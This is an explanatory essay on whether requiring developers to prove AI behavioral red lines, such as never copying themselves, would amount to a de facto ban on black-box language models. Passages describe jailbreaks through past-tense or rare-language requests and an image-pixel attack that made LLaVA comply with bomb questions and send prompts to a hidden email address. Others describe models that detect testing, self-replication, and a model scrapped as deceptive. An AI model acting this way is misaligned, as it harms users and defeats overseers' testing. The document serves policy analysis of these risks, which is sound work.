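# Would provable behavioral red lines amount to a ban on black-box language models?

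## Background: red lines, proof and opaque models

A behavioral red line is a clearly defined act that an AI system must never perform, whoever asks for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and others at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he founded, want governments to require developers to prove that a system will comply with such lines before releasing it. Systems without that proof would be kept off the market. Today's chatbots and agents are built on language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and act. Researchers and companies disagree about whether such models could ever meet the requirement, and about what should happen if they could not.

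Suppose a law had one red line, which required developers to show that their systems will never copy themselves without permission. Could any company still sell a current language model? In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned that small models may be months away from copying themselves on consumer devices. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* lists smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes among these devices. "A replicator like this would be challenging to shut down," the company said, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Under a duty of proof, though, how dangerous a model is does not settle whether it can stay on sale. A model that would never copy itself in a thousand years of use would still be kept off the market if its developer had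 no way to show this.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers run the formula on text from across the internet, and whenever its prediction is off, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the word that did come next more probable. The *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum, puts the number of these adjustments at quintillions or more. If p(w | t) is the probability that the model gives to word w after text t, training adjusts the parameters to make −log p(w | t) small on average over the training text, and this quantity does not measure honesty, harm or copying.

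This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments. In a second stage, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check in mathematics or programming, and penalize the rest. They alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. They may then turn the model into an agent by connecting it to a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. This last step matters for the red line against self-copying because an agent with a command line and a network connection has at least the means to start a copy of itself, unlike a model that only returns text to a reader.

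No one writes down a language model's behavior. A programmer can check whether an ordinary program copies files by looking for the instruction that does so, but a language model contains no such instruction. Any ability it has to copy files is spread over many parameters that also serve other purposes, which is why Russell calls these systems "grown" rather than designed, as Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*.

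Language models are called black boxes because people can inspect their inner workings but cannot understand them well enough to predict the models' behavior. This opacity is a matter of degree. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's computations can be traced through its individual neurons, using about as few units as the special decomposition tools that researchers had thought necessary. Such tracing helps explain how a model produced an output that people have already seen, but a duty of proof concerns outputs that nobody has seen yet.

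A developer can find out what a model does with a given prompt by running it, but there are too many prompts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of a thousand fragments each, and an agent also takes in web pages and files that its developer never chose. Any claim about untested inputs requires either an understanding of the model's parameters or an assumption that those inputs resemble the tested ones. That assumption has failed in known cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards that users got around by writing in a language uncommon in the training data or by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

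### Acts, uses and capabilities

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of a red line to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. In AI policy the phrase now has several meanings, and what a developer would have to prove depends on which one is used.

A ban on a use restricts what people may do with an AI system, while a behavioral red line restricts what the system itself may do, and so binds its developer. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which Russell wrote with eight other members of a Forum council, illustrates both with surveillance. The European Union's AI Act restricts how people may use AI-based video surveillance. A behavioral red line would forbid an agent to spy through a webcam even if spying would help it fulfil a legitimate request. The state normally punishes forbidden uses after they happen, as it does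 other human conduct, but it can regulate a system's behavior in advance through design requirements, as it does for other technology. There may also be no guilty person to punish when a system crosses a behavioral line. For example, a chatbot can make a false and defamatory statement about someone even though its user asked an innocent question.

Other red lines concern capabilities. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate is mostly about these, with the burden on developers to show that a model lacks a specified dangerous ability. A model that can copy itself but would never do so satisfies a behavioral red line against self-copying but violates a capability one. Repeated failure under favorable test conditions is some evidence that a model lacks an ability, while confidence that a model won't use an ability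 it has requires knowing when and why it acts.

Proving that a system respects a behavioral line requires a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. For self-copying, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) offers a usable start: the system creates, without human assistance, a running and separate copy with the same functions as its own. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is much harder to specify, according to the World Economic Forum article, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. Under the article's criteria, lines should be clear, obviously justified and universal. They should also raise engineering standards by being hard to comply with, well beyond what a simple filter on the system's outputs could achieve. This last condition bears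 directly on the dispute about bans because it makes the difficulty of compliance intentional.

### Four grades of proof

"Proof" in this debate ranges from mathematics to reasoned argument, and the grades demand very different knowledge of the system.

A **formal proof** is a mathematical demonstration, checkable by computer, that a mathematical description of a system satisfies a stated property. For a red line, the property would be that no input leads to the forbidden act. The developer needs an exact specification of that property and a description of the system and its surroundings that is accurate enough for the result to apply to the real system. A language model's developer already has part of this description, since it has every parameter, but lacks a way to express "copies itself" in terms of those numbers and a method of reasoning about all inputs at once in a network of that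 size.

**Quantified risk analysis** estimates how often a specified failure will occur by tracing it to failures of individual parts. Nuclear operators do this with fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of faults that could damage a reactor core. They need to know what the parts are, how often each one fails and whether the failures are independent. A regulator can question these assumptions. *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, an essay by Russell reprinted in the blog post *Red Lines* (2025), gives the example of two tubes that may not fail independently because they came from the same manufacturer. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for the inside of a language model.

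**A statistical bound** is an upper limit on a failure rate, inferred with a stated confidence from a sample of tests. It requires good reason to believe that the tests resemble actual use, but no knowledge of the model's inner workings, so it is the obvious candidate for a black box. However, malicious users search for the prompts that a random sample would miss. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so good behavior in the sample may not carry over. Medical regulators face a milder version of this problem when they decide whether a trial on adults supports a conclusion about children.

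**A safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. It can include any of the other grades, and what the developer must know depends on the argument. Some safety cases rest on a model's inability to do something dangerous. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench to test models on the component tasks of self-replication, reasoning that a model that cannot perform them probably cannot replicate. Such an argument does not require understanding the model, but it no longer holds once the model gains the missing ability. It may still be available for some systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of replication and found that neither had demonstrated sustained self-replication across realistic obstacles.

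The answer to the question about the self-copying law therefore depends on what evidence the law requires. If it required formal proof, every current language model would fail. If it accepted a safety case based on a model's inability to copy itself, a weak model might pass this year, but its successor might fail.

### The claim in five steps

Russell's argument runs through several statements and talks. Put in order, it has five steps:

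1. Release requires a high-confidence showing that the system will not cross the line.
2. Such a showing requires predicting the system's behavior.
3. Nobody can predict a language model's behavior.
4. So developers cannot release language models.
5. So developers will build AI from parts that they understand.

Step 1 is a choice for legislators, and Russell is not the only one urging it. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, signatories including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also ask regulators to withhold approval until developers show that their systems will not cross the lines. How much confidence counts as "high" is undecided and could vary with the harm. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Russell might accept a system that impersonates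 a human once a month, but would want the yearly chance of human extinction held to about one in 100 million.

Whether step 2 holds depends on what "predicting" means. Ruling out an act requires predicting only that it will not occur, even if the rest of the behavior is unpredictable. For example, the programmers of a strong chess program can prove that it will make only legal moves, though nobody can foresee which ones. In this narrow sense, step 2 is hard to deny for formal proof. It is weaker for a statistical bound, which limits how often the act occurs without identifying when, and for an argument from inability, which concerns what the system can do at all. If a law accepted those two grades of proof, step 4 would not necessarily follow from step 1.

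Step 3 has to use the same narrow sense, or the argument relies on two meanings of one word. Even in that sense, step 3 has good support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts AI with mature safety-critical industries and finds that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviors. That could change, and step 4 holds only as long as step 3 does.

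Step 5 is a forecast about an industry, not a logical consequence of the other steps. *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024) describes the alternative, which Russell calls well-founded AI, as composed of elements that people understand, joined in ways that they understand, so that engineers can analyze the whole as they would a nuclear plant or an airplane. Companies shut out of a market might build well-founded AI. They might also move to another country, put the language model inside software whose limits they can verify, or lobby to repeal the law.

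### Three meanings of "ban"

Whether step 4 describes a ban depends on which of three meanings the word has. The first is a prohibition by name, such as the EU AI Act's prohibition of social scoring and certain other uses. The second is a de facto ban, a rule that forbids nothing by name but that a whole class of products cannot satisfy. The third is a bar that lifts once proof exists. A new drug, for example, cannot be sold until its maker has shown what the law requires, and hardly anyone would call this a ban on drugs.

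A duty of proof for red lines does not prohibit language models by name, but if no developer can currently supply the proof, it is a de facto ban. The ban could later lift for language models only if such proof is possible for them at all. In Stellar Moments' account, Russell suggests that training a giant black box may not be "feasible" because the method does not support the guarantees that people need. In that case, the ban would remain for language models even after other kinds of AI could meet the duty.

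People on both sides switch between these meanings. Russell complained in a World Economic Forum podcast that some readers read an open letter he had signed as a call to ban AI research, when it asked for a pause on more powerful models so that regulation could catch up.

Critics make two main objections to the duty of proof. The first is that legislators should not impose it because it demands something nobody knows how to provide. The second is that its supporters intend it to stop development, though they present that outcome as a side effect.

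Critics who call the duty unrealistic dispute step 1. They have some support among people who build these systems, though on a related question. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees disagreed about red lines for automated AI research, and one researcher at a leading laboratory said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were keeping to the rules. But critics who reject the duty because no model could meet it have accepted steps 2 to 4 and are using them as evidence. Critics who allege bad faith dispute step 5. They think step 4 is the real goal and the promised shift to understandable AI is either a pretext or a hope with little basis.

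Neither reply gives a reason to think a language model could pass. Anyone who wants to keep both the duty and the models has to overcome step 2 by finding a demonstration that needs less prediction, or step 3 by making the models more predictable.

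## Stuart Russell's proposal and the replies to it

Russell proposed a duty of proof to the US Senate twice in 2023. In July he told a Judiciary subcommittee, in the *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, that makers of reactors, aircraft, medicines and sandwiches must show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them. He wrote that AI companies should have to do the same, and "if that's not possible, so be it."

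At that stage he said more about penalties than about proof. In September, at the CogX festival in London, he suggested that any system that crossed a red line should come off the market at once and its developer should pay 10 percent of its annual revenue. He said this would give companies "a huge incentive" to design their systems properly (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). Penalties alone do not block a release in advance, so a company that did not know whether its model would ever copy itself could still release it and take the chance.

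In his December statement to the Senate forum, Russell wrote that "safe" was too vague a requirement for a law, but that governments could "at minimum require proofs" that systems will not do certain obviously unacceptable things. He gave three examples: copying themselves or infiltrating other computers, divulging classified information that bears on national security, and defaming real people. He still called for removal and fines if a system crossed a line anyway. For open-source models, which anyone can download, he wanted every copy to register itself and to contain code that would let a regulator shut it down.

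Some of these examples are easier to specify than others. Copying and intrusion are operations on computers, so an engineer can at least begin to define them. Defamation depends largely on whether a statement is false, so a complete specification would have to settle what is true of every living person. To specify a rule against disclosing classified information, a developer would need to know which facts are secret, and a government could hardly hand over the list. The World Economic Forum article that Russell co-wrote in March 2025 concedes that defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries, so one of his original examples conflicts with the article's own criteria of clarity and universality. The article also says that not every line on its list should necessarily become law.

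Russell was open about wanting to change how companies build AI. In the December statement he called further research on predictable and controllable systems an important "side-effect" of the rules. By March 2025 he and his co-authors called advancing safety engineering the "desired effect." Russell has stated this aim publicly since 2023, so critics who accuse the proposal's supporters of a hidden aim must mean a different one.

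### Why test results would not satisfy him

Russell would not accept a developer's test results as meeting the duty. He explained why in *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (2024), an interview with Imane Bello of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. OpenAI tested GPT-4 at length before releasing it, he said, but people then found short strings of characters that got it to do what its training was supposed to prevent.

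He and his colleagues had done the same with a picture. They took an image of the Eiffel Tower and searched for pixel changes, too small to see, that would make LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text, likely to begin its answer with "Sure", even when the question was how to make a bomb. Twenty or thirty changes to a million-pixel image were enough. The same method could hide an email address in the picture, and the model would then send a copy of the user's next prompt to that address.

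Another case from Russell's group concerns the board game Go. Russell testified in July 2023 that the best Go programs are rated more than 1,000 points above the strongest human player, yet an average player can beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. The programs fail to recognize certain groups of connected stones, a weakness that their victories over champions had not exposed.

Systems that can plan are even harder to test because they may detect that they are being tested, for example by checking whether their internet connection is real. Testers who keep such a system offline have reason to doubt the result, but connecting it risks causing the harm they wanted to rule out. Russell told Bello that testing was "just the wrong way of thinking about this" and called for formal verification and mathematical guarantees.

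Hidden failures of this kind matter most for acts that malicious users want, such as advice on weapons. Few users try to make a chatbot defame a stranger, so a large sample of ordinary conversations is better evidence for that red line than for weapons advice, though still not proof.

### The giant birds

In his July 2024 talk at an event run by the research organization FAR AI, Russell discussed companies that say they cannot make high-confidence statements about their systems. He said this was "not the human race's problem" and came from "the technology direction that the companies have chosen."

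He illustrated this with an alternative history of aviation, which he told more fully in Bello's interview. While engineers like the Wright brothers are still calculating lift and drag, breeders produce birds that can each carry 100 passengers. After spending 30 years and hundreds of billions of dollars, the breeders ask the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a license. The FAA objects that the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, and tells the breeders to come back with quantitative guarantees of safety. In the FAR AI version, the breeders lobby Congress to get rid of the regulations instead.

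The story makes a fair point that if passengers need a certain level of safety, neither the breeders' ignorance of how birds work nor the money they have spent is a reason to lower it. Russell also accuses AI companies of the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with a project because of what it has already cost. That charge is less convincing, because a company with paying customers also has future income to protect.

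The story gives weaker support to a duty of proof, because these birds fail their tests. A regulator can ground a bird that eats passengers without knowing why it does so. In 2026, OpenAI similarly scrapped a model that it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The harder case is a bird that has carried a million passengers without eating one, although its breeders still cannot explain why. Russell's imaginary FAA might license that bird, since in the FAR AI version of the story the agency wants safety "with very high probability" and few accidents over time, not an explanation of the bird. Such a record would be harder for a language model to achieve, because some chatbot users, unlike airline passengers,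 deliberately search for inputs that make the system behave dangerously.

Listeners also know that airplanes will be invented. When the FAA turns the breeders away, the public loses some years of air travel and then gets something better. With AI, nobody knows how long the wait would be or whether the replacement could do the same things.

### What Russell concedes

Russell does not claim to have a replacement for black-box language models. He told the FAR AI audience that researchers were not ready to tell people to "throw away your ChatGPT or your Gemini" and buy something else. He was discussing assistance games, a design in which the machine has to act in people's interests while remaining uncertain what those interests are. Researchers had got such a system to help players build things in the computer game Minecraft.

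In Paris, Russell also mentioned probabilistic programming, in which engineers write down what is uncertain and how the parts of a problem affect one another. People still have to supply the structure of these programs because machines cannot yet learn it from scratch. He thought the approach was more promising in the long run for both ability and safety, and spoke of what "we might see" in 20 years.

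As an interim measure, Russell proposed formal oracles, systems that only choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. He said they would be "reasonably easy to prove safe" and could still be very valuable. He offered them as a third option if the world ever had to choose between shutting down AI and "driving off the cliff." They might preserve some of AI's scientific value, but they would not replace a chatbot that drafts letters or an agent that books travel.

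In 2024, Russell guessed that language models would reach a plateau, partly because developers were running out of good text and partly because the models learned a patchwork of approximations where a person would grasp a general rule. But in September 2026 Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer. Keeping language models off the market would now mean giving up much more than Russell's forecast implied, but faster progress also makes a failure more dangerous.

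Russell also concedes that a system could respect every red line and still do harm, so he calls red lines "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. In July 2023 he admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. There was also no accepted template for a safe design, as there is for standard nuclear plants. Red lines are a fallback for a regulator who cannot define "safe" or "dangerous" but can name some acts that almost everyone rejects.

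His standard of proof has also varied. The World Economic Forum article calls formal proof the "gold standard" for software but adds that "other approaches are possible." It suggests that certification might require a safety case, backed by built-in safeguards in case the reasoning is wrong, and acknowledges concerns about whether compliance is technically feasible. The article has nine authors and may be a compromise, but its standard is much easier to meet than the mathematical guarantees Russell had demanded in Paris eight months earlier.

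### One chance in 100 million

Russell went further towards a graded standard in January 2026, in a webinar of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which he leads. According to Stellar Moments' summary, he suggested limits of one impersonation per month and a one-in-100-million chance of extinction per year.

A numerical limit makes it possible to calculate how much testing would be enough. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so n trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

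A law limiting a chatbot service to one impersonation a month would need to specify whether the limit applies to the whole service or to each user. For a service with a billion conversations a day, one impersonation a month across the whole service is one in 30 billion conversations. To support a claim that it meets this limit before release, the developer would need about 90 billion conversations without an impersonation, or three months of full traffic, and a reliable way to check each one. If the limit were one a month per user, a service with 100 million users could impersonate people 100 million times a month and still comply.

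For extinction, the same formula requires 300 million years of operation without a disaster. No test program can provide that, so support for a claim that the risk is this low has to come from reasoning about how the system works. Russell's objection to black boxes is therefore hardest to answer in the case of extinction.

Still, a red line prohibits an act, so a regulator would have to estimate how often that act would lead to extinction. If one unauthorized self-replication in a thousand did, the limit for self-replication would be one in 100,000 per year. If only one in a million did, the limit would be one in 100 per year. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, and the choice changes the required evidence by a factor of 1,000. Since a model has to satisfy every red line that applies to it, its developer's chances depend on the line where the evidence falls furthest short.

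### Whether Russell calls it a ban

Russell does not call the effect on language models a ban in these statements. In his July 2023 testimony, he used the word for a prohibition on algorithms that can decide to kill people. In reporting on Russell's CogX talk, Taylor wrote of "bans" on behaviors such as self-replication.

Russell's own phrases describe different outcomes. His answer in Paris to companies that do not know how to keep their systems within the lines was "that's tough. Come back when you do know," which describes a prohibition that ends once they learn how. In the January 2026 webinar, he doubted that giant black boxes are "feasible" at all, which implies a permanent prohibition. In that case, "de facto ban" would be accurate whether or not he accepted the term.

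He returned to the more hopeful version in September 2026, after Amodei proposed that companies slow the improvement of their models. Amodei had compared this to the safety car in Formula 1, which makes drivers slow down without stopping the race. Russell rejected the comparison, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article in the *Guardian*. He said that a new aircraft enters service only when it has passed all its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He likened the alternative to Boeing releasing a new plane every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests.

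The comparison with aircraft is odd coming from someone who had told Bello that testing was the wrong approach. The two positions are consistent if aircraft tests count as evidence only because engineers understand the design well enough to know what to test. On that reading, language models fail because their developers don't know enough to make test results conclusive, and a developer who gained that knowledge could try again.

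### "We don't know how to comply"

Russell often repeats the companies' main reply. In his webinar version, they say they don't know how to meet any requirement on risk, so governments aren't allowed to impose one. He attributes this reply to the companies in general, without naming one or citing a document. Their public statements are more careful. In 2023 Google called AI "too important not to regulate," as Taylor reported, but wanted rules that were proportionate to the risks and left room for innovation. Amodei comes closer to admitting that companies don't know how to meet such requirements. He wants to slow progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up," which implies that prevention is falling behind, but not that guarantees are impossible.

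Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, raised the geopolitical objection at CogX. If regulation makes innovation too difficult, he said, "we will become dependent on China for our basic goods and services." Russell answered in the webinar that China has "maybe the strictest AI regulation in the world." That makes China look less like an unregulated rival, but a country that bars its own language models still gives an advantage to any country that allows them, however strict that country's other rules are.

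Russell's better answer is that the companies chose a technology about which nobody can make the required statements, and could have chosen another. This explains why the companies are to blame, but it doesn't justify taking a useful service away from people who did not choose the technology. That loss is easy to justify if it prevents extinction or an engineered epidemic. It is much harder to justify for defamation, where courts already let newspapers publish without proving that they will never libel anyone, and make them pay damages when they do.

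### People come without guarantees too

A critic can ask why software should have to meet a higher standard than the people society trusts with dangerous work. Nobody can prove that a pilot will never crash a plane on purpose, or that a clerk with a security clearance will never leak a file. Employers rely instead on training, licenses, supervision and the threat of prison. Even the airplane that replaces Russell's giant bird has a human pilot, whose brain is also an opaque product of evolution.

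A license examination works because people who pass it tend to be competent in related situations too. That inference is harder to make about machines, partly because people have long experience of one another and much less of machines. Russell gave Bello an example from the early days of ChatGPT. Asked whether an elephant or a cat is bigger, it answered correctly, but asked which is not bigger, it replied that neither was bigger than the other. A person who picked the elephant by picturing the two animals could not have given the second answer. Today's models are far better, but the example shows why an examiner cannot assume that a machine's right answers have the same basis as a person's.

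Russell said in the webinar that approval chains and waiting periods suit slow humans, and designers will have to build equivalents into AI systems that decide in milliseconds. A flaw in a model is also present in every copy a company runs, whereas a disloyal clerk is one person in one office.

These differences justify treating AI systems more strictly than people, but not necessarily requiring proof. A company could slow an agent down, have a person approve its important actions and limit the number of copies. A standard closer to the one for employees would be defensible for an agent restricted in these ways, but not for a system that acts unsupervised in a million places at once.

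### Building first, making safe later

Some critics think it is too early for strict rules. David van Weel of NATO told the CogX audience that rules based on where AI stands now would be obsolete within two years and would "probably inhibit innovation." LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman wanted development to speed up and called an open letter asking for a six-month pause "foolish," in Taylor's account.

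One of Russell's examples supports his critics. Early domestic electricity caused frequent fires and electrocutions, and insurers responded by creating Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies products. Russell used this example in the webinar to show that safety standards can help a technology spread. But the standards came after people had wired their homes, and insurers learned what to look for from the fires. A law requiring proof of safety before anyone sold a light bulb might have delayed both the accidents and what insurers learned from them.

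Van Weel's worry about obsolete rules applies less to red lines than to most regulation. A rule that AI systems must not copy themselves does not mention neural networks or any other method, so it can still apply when the methods change.

Learning from accidents also requires that people survive them and that someone can pay for the damage. In Paris, Russell gave the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that had just disabled Windows computers around the world. He guessed that it caused $100 billion in damage, give or take a factor of ten, but CrowdStrike's contract limited its liability to refunding the price of the software. He told Bello that liability "simply doesn't work as a deterrent."

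By January 2026 he had a higher opinion of liability. Stellar Moments reports that he made his strongest case in the webinar for it, because companies that have to pay for harm need insurance and insurers demand safety measures. Liability could still run into the same obstacle, since an insurer that cannot estimate the risk of an opaque model may refuse to cover it, or may charge so much that the developer cannot afford to release it. Insurance also cannot cover extinction. Building first is a reasonable policy for harms like defamation, which courts can correct one case at a time, but a poor one for a system that might spread until no one can switch it off.

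Roeland Decorte, who runs a startup that uses AI to extract health data from sound, accepted more of Russell's diagnosis but rejected his remedy. He told Taylor that regulators would never have the expertise to know what is in an individual algorithm, so people who fear for humanity should invest in explainable AI. A duty of proof partly meets this objection because the developer has to explain the system and the regulator checks the result. Decorte's plan also depends on somebody paying for explainable AI while opaque models sell well, and Russell complains that companies have mostly not done this when free to choose.

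### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to treating AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, as many AI safety proposals do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet. If AI is a normal technology, its safety depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with what protections, so examining the model alone cannot establish that it is safe.

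Russell told the Senate forum about a demonstration at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, in which a member of the UK's AI safety institute had a language model write to a fictional Harvard student about problems with registration and fees. The letter linked to a copy of the university's login page designed to capture passwords. The same letter would have been routine if Harvard had sent it with a link to its real login page. A model that sees only a request for the letter may have no way to tell the two cases apart, so a proof about the model could not guarantee that it never helps with fraud.

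Russell agrees that safety is "context dependent, culture dependent," as he said at FAR AI, which is why he asks for proof about a few definite acts rather than about safety as a whole. The objection that safety depends on context therefore applies most strongly to red lines such as defamation and weapons advice, where the same words can be harmful or harmless. It applies less to self-copying and intrusion, which leave traces on computers that an engineer can define.

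Even these lines depend partly on context. Security firms break into their clients' computers with permission, and companies start extra copies of their own models when demand rises. Only unauthorized break-ins and copies are forbidden, and inspecting a model's parameters can't show whether an act is authorized, because that depends on people and contracts. But software can record authorizations, so a developer could try to prove that the programs around a model block every copy and login that a person has not approved. This would not require explaining the model itself.

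## How reactors, medicines and aircraft software are shown to be safe

Step 2 of Russell's argument holds that showing a system will stay within a red line requires predicting its behavior. He often compares AI with reactors, medicines and aircraft. These industries are a good test of the step because their regulators have had to decide what counts as evidence of safety, and they decided differently. Nuclear engineers infer a plant's safety from its parts, while a drug maker can win approval for a compound even if nobody can fully explain how it works. Aviation authorities are still working out what to require of neural networks.

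### Reactors: fault trees and shared causes

A fault tree starts from an event engineers want to avoid, such as damage to a reactor core, and works back to the failures that could cause it. An event at an AND gate happens only if all the failures below it happen, while an event at an OR gate happens if any one of them does. Engineers assign a probability to each failure at the bottom and combine the probabilities up the tree. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate and, if they are small, roughly add at an OR gate.

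Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough on its own, and each fails to start with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both, such as a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. That cause disables both pumps with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. Independent failures add only 0.0009² = 0.00000081, so the total is about one in 10,000, roughly 100 times higher than if all failures were independent.

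The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes." The pump calculation uses the simplest model of them, the beta factor model. This model assumes that a common cause stops every component in the group, as the software company PTC explains on its help page *Beta Factor Model*. A third identical pump would therefore barely reduce the risk, because the probability that a shared cause disables all three is still 0.0001. A pump from another maker with a different source of power would help much more. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the plant's backup diesel generators at once, and three reactor cores melted.

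Engineers must know how the parts of a plant connect, but they can take a pump's failure rate from maintenance records without analyzing the metal in its bearings. *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Stockton, 2003), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), studied common-cause failures of pumps. The fraction of failures attributed to common causes also partly substitutes for missing knowledge, because according to the IAEA it covers dependencies whose mechanisms the plant model does not represent explicitly. A fault tree can therefore include an opaque part, provided it has a track record and engineers know what depends on it.

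The usual US benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, began as a guideline for judging plants, and operators did not have to prove they met it before starting a reactor. It is therefore less strict than Russell suggests in the essay reprinted in *Red Lines*, where he writes that operators must prove that the expected time before core damage exceeds "a stipulated minimum." The NRC's safety goal policy did not set a figure for core damage, according to a staff paper by the NRC (1997). One commissioner suggested 1 in 10,000 in separate remarks attached to the policy, and an advisory committee proposed the same number as a subsidiary objective in May 1987. According to a later NRC paper, the committee asked in 1996 for the figure to become a fundamental goal, and the staff recommended deferring the decision.

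The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the calculations covered only damage to the core, although the pools that hold used fuel are also a serious hazard. An operator could therefore meet the target for core damage and still run a dangerous fuel pool. The group added that the NRC set no minimum standards for the calculations it required plant owners to do.

The accident record also gives some reason for caution. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison with the US guideline is rough because it never applied to Soviet or Japanese plants. Still, a single tsunami led to the loss of three of the five cores, and a fault tree can only include causes that somebody has thought of.

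### Medicines: approval without a mechanism

Surgeons have used general anesthetics since the 1840s. Pharmacologists have identified proteins in nerve cells that these drugs act on, but they still disagree about how this makes a person lose consciousness. Regulators approve new anesthetics despite this disagreement. US law requires a drug's maker to provide adequate and well-controlled studies of its effects, but not an agreed explanation of how it works.

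Russell accepts trials as a kind of proof. His essay lists medicines alongside reactors, but the evidence for medicines is error bounds from statistical sampling rather than a fault tree. If a trial can meet a duty of proof, step 2 cannot mean that every proof requires knowing the mechanism.

The bound used earlier for Russell's numerical limits, about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure, is known as the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the failure rate. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

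If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of liver failure is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. With n patients, the 95 percent bound is 3/n and the 99 percent bound is 4.6/n, so the higher confidence requires only about 50 percent more patients for the same bound. A bound ten times lower requires ten times as many patients. One case of liver failure raises the 95 percent bound to about 4.7/n. No finite trial can bring the bound to zero, so a regulator who wants to use this method for a red line has to replace "never" with a rate.

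Drug regulators accept quite high upper bounds on the risk of harm. International guidelines suggest giving a drug to about 1,500 people before approval if patients will take it for years for a condition that is not life-threatening. If none of the 1,500 suffers a particular harm, the rule of three gives a bound of one in 500. Up to 20,000 of ten million later users could then suffer that harm without contradicting the trial results. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale in the United States, when a further trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

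The bound also applies only to people like those in the trial. Thalidomide, which went on sale in West Germany as a sedative in 1957, caused severe malformations in thousands of children whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. A trial on adults who were not pregnant could not have revealed this danger, no matter how large it was.

Drug makers draw on a great deal of biology to decide which patients resemble one another. They know that age, pregnancy and liver disease change a drug's effects, and they test on animals before people. A trial can succeed without an explanation of how the drug works because its designers understand so much about the patients. The equivalent for language models would be knowing which prompts a model treats alike. Nobody knows much about this, as became clear when safeguards failed on requests that users had rephrased in the past tense.

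### Aircraft: proofs about small neural networks

Regulators want failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, which is too rare to confirm by testing. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight for one airplane. For software, engineers instead write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfills it, and apply the strictest checks to the code that could do the most harm. This method does not work for a neural network because no line of code corresponds to a requirement.

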